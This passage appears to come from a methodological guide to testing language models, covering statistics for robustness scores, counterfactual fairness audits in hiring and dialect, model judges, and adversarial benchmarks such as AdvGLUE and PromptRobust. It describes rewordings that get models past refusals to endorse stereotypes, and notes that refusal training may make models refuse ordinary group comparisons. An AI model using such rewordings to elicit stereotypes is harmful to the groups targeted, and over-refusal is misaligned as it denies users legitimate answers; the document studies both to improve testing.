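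Some scores need this correction more than others. Random variation between runs raises violation rates and makes worst-case results look worse, but it doesn't bias the average accuracy drop. A model that answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time will answer five identical copies of it correctly only 59 percent of the time. A worst case over five rewordings should therefore be compared with a worst case over five reruns of the original input.

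*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical variation matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Borderline questions are also the ones whose answers a slight rewording can change, so many questions will appear in both counts. This is another reason to rerun passes as well as failures, which Cho and colleagues did not do in the LLMorph study.

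### Margins of error

Even if a model gave the same answers on every run, a different set of questions would give a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation data noise, and calls the variation between runs on the same questions prediction noise. More runs reduce only the prediction noise.

Each changed question is paired with its original, so the tester should use the exact form of McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where the model went from right to wrong or the reverse. Model A had 12 changes for the worse and 3 for the better. If typing errors made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5 percent of the time. For Model B, with 6 changes for the worse and none for the better, the figure is 3.1 percent, so both drops are probably real.

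The standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary between sets of questions, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{N}}$$

where *d* is the share of questions that switched between right and wrong, $\delta$ is the accuracy drop and *N* is the number of questions. A's standard error is 3.8 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 16.4 points (9 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). B's runs from 1.3 to 10.7. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the 3-point difference between their drops has an interval from about −6 to 12. These results don't show which model is more robust by any reasonable standard.

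Ten rewordings of 100 questions aren't worth 1,000 separate questions, because a model that finds a question hard in one wording usually finds it hard in others. Miller shows how much this can matter with MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the groups gave 1.62. The usual correction for groups of equal size is

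$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

for *N* questions with *m* versions each, where *r* is the correlation between the scores of two versions of the same question. Miller's figures imply an *r* of about 0.28, which makes the 2,500 items worth about 700 independent ones. In *AgentPerturb*, each model made 300 perturbed runs per benchmark, but they all came from 25 original tasks.

Bootstrapping handles this without a formula. To get an interval for almost any of the scores above, the tester:

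1. draws as many source questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. takes every version and every rerun of each question drawn, for every model in the comparison;
3. calculates the score;
4. repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. Brittlebench resampled whole benchmarks instead. This better indicates how results would carry over to other benchmarks, but the estimate is rough because there were only six. Bootstrapping fails when every question passes, because every resample is then identical and the interval has no width. The Wilson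 interval for proportions still works in this case, giving 96.3 to 100 percent for 100 passes out of 100.

### How many questions a test needs

By convention, a test should have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect that the tester cares about, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number for a paired test of right and wrong answers. In the notation used here it is

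$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

For a 3-point drop, $\delta$ is 0.03, and the answer depends on how many questions switch between right and wrong:

| Share of questions that switch | Questions needed to detect a 3-point drop |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | about 860 |
| 15% | about 1,300 |
| 20% | about 1,740 |

In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. These are source questions, and extra rewordings only partly make up for having fewer of them. A small pilot can provide an estimate of *d*. Comparing two models' drops takes more questions than detecting either drop alone. Distinguishing A's 9-point drop from B's 6-point drop would take about 1,730 questions, again assuming that the two models' changes are unrelated.

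Adapting a formula or calculator meant for unpaired groups can easily give too small a number of questions. For two models with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, Kotawala calculates that a paired test needs 1,028 questions. Three of the five formulas and tools he checked lead to 515 if the user multiplies their figure for unpaired groups by one minus the correlation. Pairing is still very useful. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, it cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, though 11 of them still had too few questions for the difference they showed.

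When new questions are scarce, averaging repeated runs on the existing ones can make comparisons more precise. In Wang's example, which uses the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, an unpaired comparison with one run per problem can detect differences of about 11 points or more between typical models. Pairing the results by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another of Miller's examples, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

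For published comparisons that give no margins of error, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two models, with one run per question, is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where *p* is the accuracy of either model and *N* is the number of questions. At 80 percent accuracy on 500 questions, this is 1.8 points, so a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be due to chance.

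Testing many perturbations also increases the risk of false positives. If none of ten perturbations has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that adjusts for this across all the comparisons, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also checks the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. If that comparison regularly shows a difference, the margins of error are too narrow or the scoring is faulty.

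## Testing fairness by changing who is speaking or described

To test a model's fairness, a tester changes only who is making a request or whom it is about, then compares the outputs. The change can be to a name, a pronoun, a dialect or a stated group such as "Muslim" or "unemployed". These tests are based on the ideal of counterfactual fairness, which means that people should be treated as they would have been if they had belonged to another group.

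*Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Salamandra, a 7-billion-parameter Spanish model. Asked for creative hobbies for William, it suggested writing fiction, outdoor photography and joining a writing group. For Isabella, it suggested cooking, baking and making jewellery. The stereotype is visible only when the two lists are compared. One pair is weak evidence, though, since Salamandra might have suggested baking to William on a second run.

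### The speaker, the person described and the right answer

A fairness test can change the speaker by adding "An agender person asks you the following question" to a question about stress, or change the person described by asking for the key skills of "a Catholic engineer" instead of "an engineer." Romero-Arjona and colleagues tested both kinds of change on 11 models and used another model to judge whether the answers showed bias. The judge flagged 7 percent of the prompt pairs that changed the speaker and 42 percent of those that added a group to the person described.

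This doesn't show that models treat speakers more fairly, because the two tests used different questions. The second kind of prompt is also odd because people rarely mention an engineer's religion unless it matters, so there is some reason for the answer to address it. Names and dialect are more natural cues, but they carry other information too.

The tester also has to decide whether the answer should stay the same when the attribute changes. Advice on formatting a spreadsheet should not depend on the user's sex. But lower abdominal pain in a woman of childbearing age can be a sign of ectopic pregnancy, so a medical answer that ignored her sex would be worse. Romero-Arjona and colleagues found similar problems in their own tests. For example, one prompt asked for a ranking of religious texts from a Christian and then a Jewish perspective, and those rankings ought to differ. When the attribute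 matters, the tester needs to write down the correct answer for each group and check the model's answers against them, because equal answers may be wrong for one group.

### Flips and gaps

For labels, there are two things to measure. Suppose a tester makes *N* pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's group. In *b* pairs only the applicant from group A gets an interview, and in *c* pairs only the one from group B does. Then

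$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

The flip rate is the violation rate for these pairs, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' interview rates. Both measures are needed because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap.

Real models show this too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one applicant had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model had to say "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The first two rows of the table are invented, and the others come from this audit.

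| Case | Pairs | Only the White name succeeds | Only the Black name succeeds | Flip rate | Gap (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many flips that cancel | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| Few flips, all against one group | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 2% | +2.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24,024 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24,024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 24,024 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.1 points |
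| Gemma 4 31B | 24,024 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.7 points |

GPT-5.4 mini changed its decision about three times as often as Gemma 4, but only Gemma's gap was statistically significant. A tester would therefore rank Gemma as the fairer model by flip rate but the less fair one by gap.

Like any violation rate, the flip rate includes run-to-run variation, which cancels out of the gap on average. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero to prevent this variation, but that often doesn't work. Without reruns of unchanged applications, we can't tell how many of GPT-5.4 mini's 1,775 flips were due to the names.

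The importance of a gap also depends on how common the outcome is. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to 91 percent of applicants, so its 2.1-point gap is small relative to the interview rate, but it means the model rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names. US employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In the same audit, Claude 3 Haiku had an overall interview rate of 25 percent and favoured women by 5.8 points. Its rates were therefore roughly 22 percent for men and 28 percent for women, a ratio of 0.79.

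Averages over one attribute can also hide disparities between combinations of attributes, which intersectional testing is designed to find. Suppose a model selects for interview 60 percent of White men, 40 percent of White women, 40 percent of Black men and 60 percent of Black women. If the four groups are the same size, the average is 50 percent for men, women, Black applicants and White applicants, even though White women and Black men are selected less often than the other two groups. To find this disparity, the tester has to test every combination of attributes and report each result separately.

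### Hiring audits

The direction of bias in hiring tests has changed since the early ChatGPT models. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the only 2023 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by about as much as US employers did in a field experiment with some 83,000 applications. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for testing many models. Of the 12 later models with results for gender, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

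The audit included only one model from 2023, so it can't establish what that generation was like in general, and its newest model dates from April 2026. It also used only one short prompt, and the choice of prompt may matter a great deal. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which more realistic hiring context produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias failed in that setting.

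Keita and colleagues found a gap in the other direction when they asked models about salaries instead of interviews. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher average estimates, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. Differences by race were less consistent.

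Both audits tested GPT-4o mini. It favoured women by 1.9 points when choosing whom to interview, but as a recruiter it estimated that the men would earn $899 more on average. A company that tested only one of these decisions could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

The salary audit changed more than names. The male versions also had descriptions such as "technical lead", while the female versions had descriptions such as "people manager", so a difference in salary estimates might not be a response to gender. To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues ran a further experiment on 300 résumés and four models. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. The male versions' descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the effect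 of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

Even a name alone can suggest education, income, citizenship and age as well as race, so a gap between "Emily" and "Lakisha" may partly reflect assumptions about class. The gap could still harm a real Lakisha, but the tester can't be sure that race alone caused it. Using many names per group helps keep one unusual name from deciding the result. A tester can also choose names that suggest similar incomes and ages, and ask the model what it infers from them. When Keita and colleagues checked how four models read their full profiles, the models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They identified only 48 percent of the Native American versions and 8 percent of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A small gap for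 Native American candidates could therefore mean that the models missed the cue.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the applicant's name. They ran every version twice to see how much the summaries varied when the name stayed the same, a control that most of these studies lack. They measured how assertive the summary's final, evaluative sentence made the applicant sound, and how subjective its wording was. Changing the name produced unusually large differences more often than rerunning the same name did in the three open models, but barely added to the variation between reruns in GPT-4o mini.

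In the reruns, between 72 and 88 percent of the cases in which a name change had an unusually large effect also varied unusually widely when the name stayed the same. Name changes mostly made unstable cases more unstable. Employers can therefore find most of the fragile cases by running each application through the model twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the applicants. When GPT-4o mini scored full résumés, its scores differed detectably between racial groups, and 5.6 percent of pairs fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6 out of 10. When it saw only the evaluative sentence from a summary by Gemma, the group differences disappeared, but the share of pairs split by the pass mark rose to 8.8 percent. Anyone measuring only group differences would have seen this as an improvement.

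### Dialect and advice

Dialect reveals something about the speaker even when the text doesn't state it. In matched guise probing, the tester shows a model two versions of a text, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asks about the author. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how Hofmann and colleagues did this with tweets and five models, the newest being GPT-4. The models linked the African American English versions with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality.

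In that test, the crowdworkers who translated the tweets into standard English followed instructions that also led them to change the vocabulary and make the text more formal. Some of the difference may therefore be a response to informal writing. A tester could check this by adding a third version in informal standard English.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)* tested only examples that human annotators found natural and on which the model's prediction was stable. It found that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters were more likely to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were the strongest trigger. Adjusting the models' internal activations as they ran gave about twice the improvement of the best alternative. Whether this tendency is a fault depends on the task.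 Someone who asks for the next line of their own story probably wants it in the same dialect, but someone who writes to a bank's chatbot may find it strange if it replies in their dialect.

A model's advice can also depend on names. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Salinas and colleagues that found less favourable advice for names associated with women and racial minorities. They also cite Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025), who compared three tasks and found that bias was strongest in advice on salary negotiations and negligible in answers to benchmark questions. Equal benchmark accuracy across groups is therefore weak evidence that a model gives them equally good advice.

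### Comparing tone and sentiment

Sentiment programs usually label a free-text answer positive or negative, and tone programs label it with an emotion such as happiness, anger or fear. Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used both on answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3. They filled 12 question templates with attributes such as religion, occupation and marital status to make 4,700 source inputs. They then added, removed, replaced, reordered or reworded the attributes and checked whether the sentiment and tone of the answer stayed the same.

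Both models had far more tone violations than sentiment violations. Removing every attribute led to about 2,200 tone violations for GPT-4, while its sentiment violations typically numbered between 300 and 600 per relation. For Llama 3, most relations produced between 1,500 and 2,500 tone violations and fewer than 500 sentiment violations. Reddy and colleagues conclude that tone is more sensitive to unfairness.

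It's more sensitive, but much of what it detects is probably not unfairness. The relation with the most tone violations for Llama 3 only reordered the facts about a person, for example by changing "a 30-year-old African American software engineer" to "an African American software engineer, 30 years old". The person's group is the same in both versions, so a different tone can't show that the model treats one group worse than another. Other kinds of reordering found fewer violations, but if their counts were anywhere near 1,500, most of the tone violations for Llama 3 could have come from wording and chance.

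Tone labels also change more easily because there are more of them. If a program picked one of five emotions at random for each answer, two answers would get different labels 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it picked between two sentiment labels. Some changes of tone are appropriate. For example, one template asked how the model felt about its marital status, and an answer about being widowed should sound sadder than one about being married.

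The templates were also unnatural because they asked the model about its own life. GPT-4 answered a question about being a Hispanic, widowed lawyer by describing the outlook such a person might have. When "a lawyer" became "an artist", it replied that it was an AI without personal experiences. Reddy and colleagues give this as an example of a fairness violation. The answers are inconsistent, but it is hard to see which group the inconsistency harms, and a rerun might have reversed them. Reddy and colleagues generated only one answer per input and did not have human judges check the violations.

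*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025), which aims to produce more varied intersectional tests, has the same problems. Its program starts with sentences about people with several attributes, swaps in other groups, makes some attributes more extreme ("financial hardship" becomes "severe financial hardship") and then tries values at the ends of a range, such as young and old. Srinivasan and Abdel used 7,000 of the 37,000 source inputs it generated. They flagged 73 percent of the pairs for changes in tone with GPT-4 and 69 percent with Llama 3, compared with 54 and 51 percent for inputs made from plain templates and 39 and 36 percent for inputs from an older grammar-based method.

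Srinivasan and Abdel take the higher rates to mean better detection of unfairness, but without human checks, the rates could equally reflect more false positives. One of their relations changes a male nurse who "is recognized" for his patient care into a female nurse who "is not recognized" for hers and requires the same tone, even though a good answer should react to the lack of recognition. Flagging a person with three attributes also doesn't show that the combination mattered, since any one of them could have caused the change.

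Sentiment scores, by contrast, can miss differences that matter. In the summaries studied by Nghiem and colleagues, average sentiment differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, even where the applicants' apparent assertiveness varied. But a classifier for assertiveness also makes errors. It gave 0.90 to a sentence that credited an applicant for a chief executive's job with "staff management" and 0.08 to one that mentioned "the ability to direct staff", though many human readers would consider the two nearly equally assertive.

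### Using a model to judge bias

A language model can compare the content of two answers as well as their tone. *Meta-Fair* uses models to write the tests and to judge most of the results. Romero-Arjona and colleagues ran 3,350 pairs of prompts on each of 11 models. The prompts covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Llama 3.3 70B was the judge for ten of the 14 relations, and the other four used rules to compare scores, rankings or fixed choices.

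The tests flagged 29 percent of the pairs as biased. Rates ranged from 21 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. They varied more by type of question than by model. The rate was 3 percent when the prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5, and 85 percent when it asked the model to complete a sentence such as "A child from a poor family would likely dream of becoming a". Such a prompt almost requires a generalisation about poor children, so the high rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests produce one.

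Two people reviewed 670 of the flagged pairs. The published precision of 92 percent leaves out pairs with a faulty prompt or a useless answer. If those pairs count as false positives, precision falls to about 80 percent. Weighting each relation by its number of flagged pairs lowers the overall rate of bias from 29 to about 24 percent.

Even that may be too high, because the reviewers knew that the tests had flagged every pair they saw. In a separate experiment, people labelled a mixture of biased and unbiased pairs. On the seven relations that gave the judge both answers, 76 percent of the pairs that Llama 3.3 classified as biased were biased, and it found 67 percent of all the biased pairs. Across nine judge models, providing both answers instead of only the answer to the changed prompt raised the share of biased pairs found from 40 to 83 percent, but it also led to more false alarms.

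Romero-Arjona and colleagues repeated 134 of the tests ten times and found that verdicts on open questions varied much more than verdicts on scores or yes-or-no answers. Repeating the tests measures how stable a verdict is. A control would also give the judge two answers to the same prompt and count how often it labeled the difference as biased.

### A high failure rate without a control

*A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models* (Vasconcelos and Canedo, 2026) shows most clearly why fairness tests need a control. The paper comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that turns goals into testable specifications. Vasconcelos and Canedo made 14,160 API calls to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, in Brazilian Portuguese. Of 8,880 test cases, 32.7 percent failed. On the counterfactual fairness test, which changed a person's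 gender, ethnicity or age, 79.2 percent failed, with similar rates for all three models.

A pair failed that test if the embedding similarity of the two answers was below 0.80 or if their sentiment differed by more than 0.30. The median similarity was 0.804, so nearly half the pairs failed on similarity alone. Vasconcelos and Canedo base the 0.80 partly on the four-fifths rule, but that rule compares an employer's selection rates for two groups, not the similarity of two texts.

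Another of their tests, which is closer to a control, changed details that should not matter, such as hobbies, pets and favourite food. Under slightly looser cut-offs, 70.0 percent of the pairs failed. This is almost as many as when protected attributes such as ethnicity were changed, so most of the 79.2 percent probably reflects how much long answers vary in general. Subtracting one rate from the other would not isolate the effect of the protected attributes, because the two tests used different scenarios and rules.

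In the test with irrelevant details, the program also recorded a changed decision, for example about credit or a job, in 478 of 1,080 pairs (44 percent). If the decisions did change, applicants from any group have good reason to object. But the program identified decisions by looking for patterns of words in long answers, and nobody checked its results. Reading 100 of those pairs would show how often the program was right, and rerunning the unchanged prompts would show how often decisions change even when the prompt stays the same.

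### Questions that invite a stereotype

A model may refuse to answer "Who do you think are lazier, men or women?" and then choose one when the wording changes. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with six relations. Four add text before the question: a note that it is hypothetical, an appeal to academic curiosity, a statement that both groups are in identical circumstances, or a related sentence from another dataset. The other two reverse the attribute ("are dishonest" becomes "are not honest") or swap the order of the groups. The groups themselves stay the same, so the relations test whether rewording overcomes a model's tendency to refuse.

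Six models each answered 385 such questions three times and were scored by the share of answers that did not endorse a stereotype. The related sentence lowered this share the most, from 61 to 34 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64 to 43 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Averaged over all six relations, the share fell by 1.7 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper's larger figures, 3.0 to 14.6 percent, are relative drops.

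The human checks were better than in most of these studies. Salimian and colleagues examined 420 of the automatic labels and found 14 mistakes. They also used a model to reject rewordings that changed the meaning, and reviewed a sample of its decisions. Some accepted changes are still debatable. One added the sentence "Both men and women are portrayed as degraded", which could easily affect an answer about laziness. The scoring also treats any choice between groups as bias, even when statistics can answer the question, such as whether White people or Pacific Islanders are poorer.

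Salimian and colleagues then trained three open models on similar questions paired with standard replies such as "I can't answer that", mixed with an equal number of factual questions. The share of acceptable answers rose from 55 to 89 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76 to 89 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and from 55 to 88 percent for a small DeepSeek model. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than 1.4 points. Putting seven examples in the prompt instead of training the models helped the DeepSeek model but made both Llama models worse.

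The gains from training are large, but the training and test questions used the same templates and the same six relations. The ordinary questions also did not compare social groups, so the models may have learned to refuse any question that compares two groups. Testing them on factual questions about groups, such as whether younger or older drivers have more accidents, would show whether they had.

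## What tests have found on classification tasks

Most published results on robustness in classification come from a few English tasks in GLUE. These tasks include labelling the sentiment of a sentence from a film review, deciding whether two questions have the same meaning, and several versions of natural language inference. Scores on these tasks have risen since 2023, but they depend heavily on how a program parses the answers.

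### AdvGLUE scores in 2023 and since

As part of a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested both models on AdvGLUE, the fixed set of altered texts that had fooled BERT and similar models, and on the unaltered versions.

| Model | Accuracy on clean texts (%) | Accuracy on AdvGLUE (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard | 92.7 | 65.8 | 26.9 |
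| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 9.4 |

The two GPT models had an advantage because nobody had chosen the altered texts to fool them. *DecodingTrust* therefore added AdvGLUE++, a set of texts altered to fool three open chat models of the time (Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna). On these texts, GPT-4 scored 56 to 63 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 49 to 60 percent, depending on which open model the texts targeted.

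Two other studies allow a comparison over time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, gave an early version of ChatGPT 576 of AdvGLUE's published items. The "attack success rate" they report is the share of wrong answers, since they list it as 50 percent for random guessing between two labels. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested later models on 576 AdvGLUE items, and their percentages are consistent with the same number of items per task as in the 2023 study. In the table, the first row comes from the 2023 study, and the last column weights each task by its number of items.

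| Model | Sentiment | Same question? | Inference, three labels | Does the text answer the question? | Inference, two labels | All 576 items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | 60 | 82 | 68 | 66 | 75 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 72 | 50 | 77 | 90 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 68 | 54 | 82 | 89 | 72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72 | 79 | 74 | 80 | 90 | 78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79 | 85 | 79 | 86 | 88 | 83 |
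| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 | 83 | 87 | 82 | 90 | 85 |

The best later models clearly do better than ChatGPT did. GPT-4o's lead of less than two points could be due to chance, and the two studies used different prompts. The items and their labels have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training.

The commercial models in this comparison are mostly small. Deniz and colleagues' main tables list "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3", but an appendix identifies them as GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The paper describes AdvGLUE as the clean condition, although AdvGLUE's texts are adversarial too. Even GPT-4 got 12 percent of the unaltered texts wrong in 2023, so without scores on those texts, we can't tell how much of a model's error rate the alterations caused.

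AdvGLUE++ results are harder to trust. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 90 percent on AdvGLUE's two-label inference task but only 53 percent on the AdvGLUE++ version, which is close to chance. GPT-4 had scored between 45 and 52 percent on it in 2023. The new attacks may be much stronger, but there is also reason to suspect the labels, because models have improved on nearly everything else while staying near chance on this task. If half of the rewrites changed the right answer but kept their original labels, a perfect reader would also score about 50 percent.

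GPT-4 scored 23 percent on question pairs altered to fool Alpaca. This is far worse than guessing, so its answers usually contradicted the official labels. Until someone checks whether GPT-4 or the labels were wrong, AdvGLUE++ is weak evidence about robustness, and so are the results Asante and colleagues obtained with it on compressed models.

Researchers can repeat only some of the old tests. Anyone with a saved copy of the weights can still run Vicuna or Llama 2. Researchers can retest a hosted model only while its provider offers the same snapshot, and the early ChatGPT study used a version that had no API.

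### Attacks on the instruction

In *PromptRobust*, first released as PromptBench, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the instruction but not the text to be classified. Changing the instruction can do more damage than changing one text, because a developer usually reuses the same instruction for every input. The researchers adapted seven methods, including TextFooler, to search for harmful typos, synonyms and added sentences.

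The average relative drop in performance was 69 percent for Vicuna, 51 percent for Llama 2 13B, 18 percent for ChatGPT and 8 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure probably understates its worst case, because the model was tested only on instructions found by attacking ChatGPT. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much. GPT-4 still lost 24 percent on sentiment classification, compared with 17 percent for ChatGPT, which contradicts the paper's statement that GPT-4 was more robust on every task.

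Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33 percent to 21 percent. Examples clarify the task, but they also show the model the expected form of the answer.

### Intent classification in 41 open models

An intent classifier turns a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" into a label that a program can act on. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its robustness test used 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible labels, and the paper discusses the 28 models that labeled more than 30 percent of the unaltered requests correctly.

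Typing errors lowered accuracy the most. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Lowercasing changed nothing in any of the 28 models. Even harmless changes usually alter an answer or two, so the requests were probably in lowercase already, in which case the test did not measure the effect of removing capital letters.

The study's most quoted comparison is between two versions of Qwen. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, 71.8 percent, but reportedly dropped 11.7 percentage points when requests contained typing errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4 percent on clean requests and reportedly dropped 1.3 points. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct where users make many typing errors.

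However, those figures can't be percentage points, because with 500 requests every drop must be a multiple of 0.2 points. They do fit relative drops. A fall from 359 correct answers to 317 for Qwen2 is 11.7 percent, and a fall from 312 to 308 for Qwen2.5 is 1.3 percent. On that reading, accuracy on mistyped requests was 63.4 percent for Qwen2 and 61.6 percent for Qwen2.5. Qwen2 lost more accuracy but was still slightly ahead with typing errors, and it was 9 points ahead without them, so the recommendation doesn't follow.

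The test also used only one random seed. Each request had its own typing errors, so Qwen2's loss of 42 correct answers would be unlikely to disappear with a second seed. Qwen2.5's loss of four is less certain because it was the smallest of 28, and the best result in a large group is usually partly due to luck.

A larger model can also misclassify a request that is disguised well enough. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty, with the hardest versions presented as bug reports. GPT-5 recognised the mathematical intent in 98 percent of the easy and medium cases and 64 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5 Nano recognised it in 93 percent of the easy cases, 64 percent of the medium ones and 34 percent of the hard ones. Some of the misclassifications in the hard cases may not be errors, since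 "software problem" is a defensible label for a bug report.

### Prompt layout and the order of options

Testers measure sensitivity to layout by keeping the question the same and varying features such as separators, spacing, capital letters and option labels. The FormatSpread method samples many such layouts and reports the gap between the best and worst accuracy. Like other worst-case scores, this gap depends on how many versions the test includes.

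In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice science questions with 12 prompt templates. Under a common scoring method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates. They also report that replacing option letters with numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

Newer research doesn't give a typical size for the drop in performance. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested layout changes on three open models, but kept only tasks on which the changes lowered performance by more than 1 percent. This suited their aim of testing a fix, but an average over those tasks would overstate the usual drop.

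To measure sensitivity to the order of options, the tester moves the options around, updates the letter of the correct answer and checks whether the model still chooses the same content. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once.

Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the answers and picks the first option whenever it doesn't know. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, it scores 60 + 40/4 = 70 percent. It scores 100 percent if the correct answer is always first and 60 percent if it is always last. This 40-point gap comes entirely from questions the model couldn't answer. A model can therefore have a large gap between its best and worst order even if its answers to the questions it knows stay the same. The templates used by Hua and colleagues changed the option labels but not the order of the options,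 so their results don't show how large this effect is in models of 2025.

### Is the sensitivity real?

Hua and colleagues argue that most of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. For multiple-choice questions, many testers count the option label with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, instead of reading its reply.

Suppose the right option is B and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model gives "B" a probability of 90 percent, so the program marks it correct. With another template, the model would reply "The correct answer is B", so it gives "The" a probability of 97 percent. The four letters share the remaining 3 percent, with "A" slightly ahead of "B". The program records A and marks the model wrong, although its full reply would have been right. If this happens on most questions, measured accuracy falls towards 25 percent,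 the lowest score Gemma 2 received.

When Hua and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each full reply with the correct answer, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The paper's text gives the gap between the best and worst templates as 17 points, probably a slip for 1.7, since a standard deviation of 0.5 across 12 templates allows a gap of at most about 2.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on a harder set of science questions.

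On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as those from a language model judge, so the improvement doesn't require a language model.

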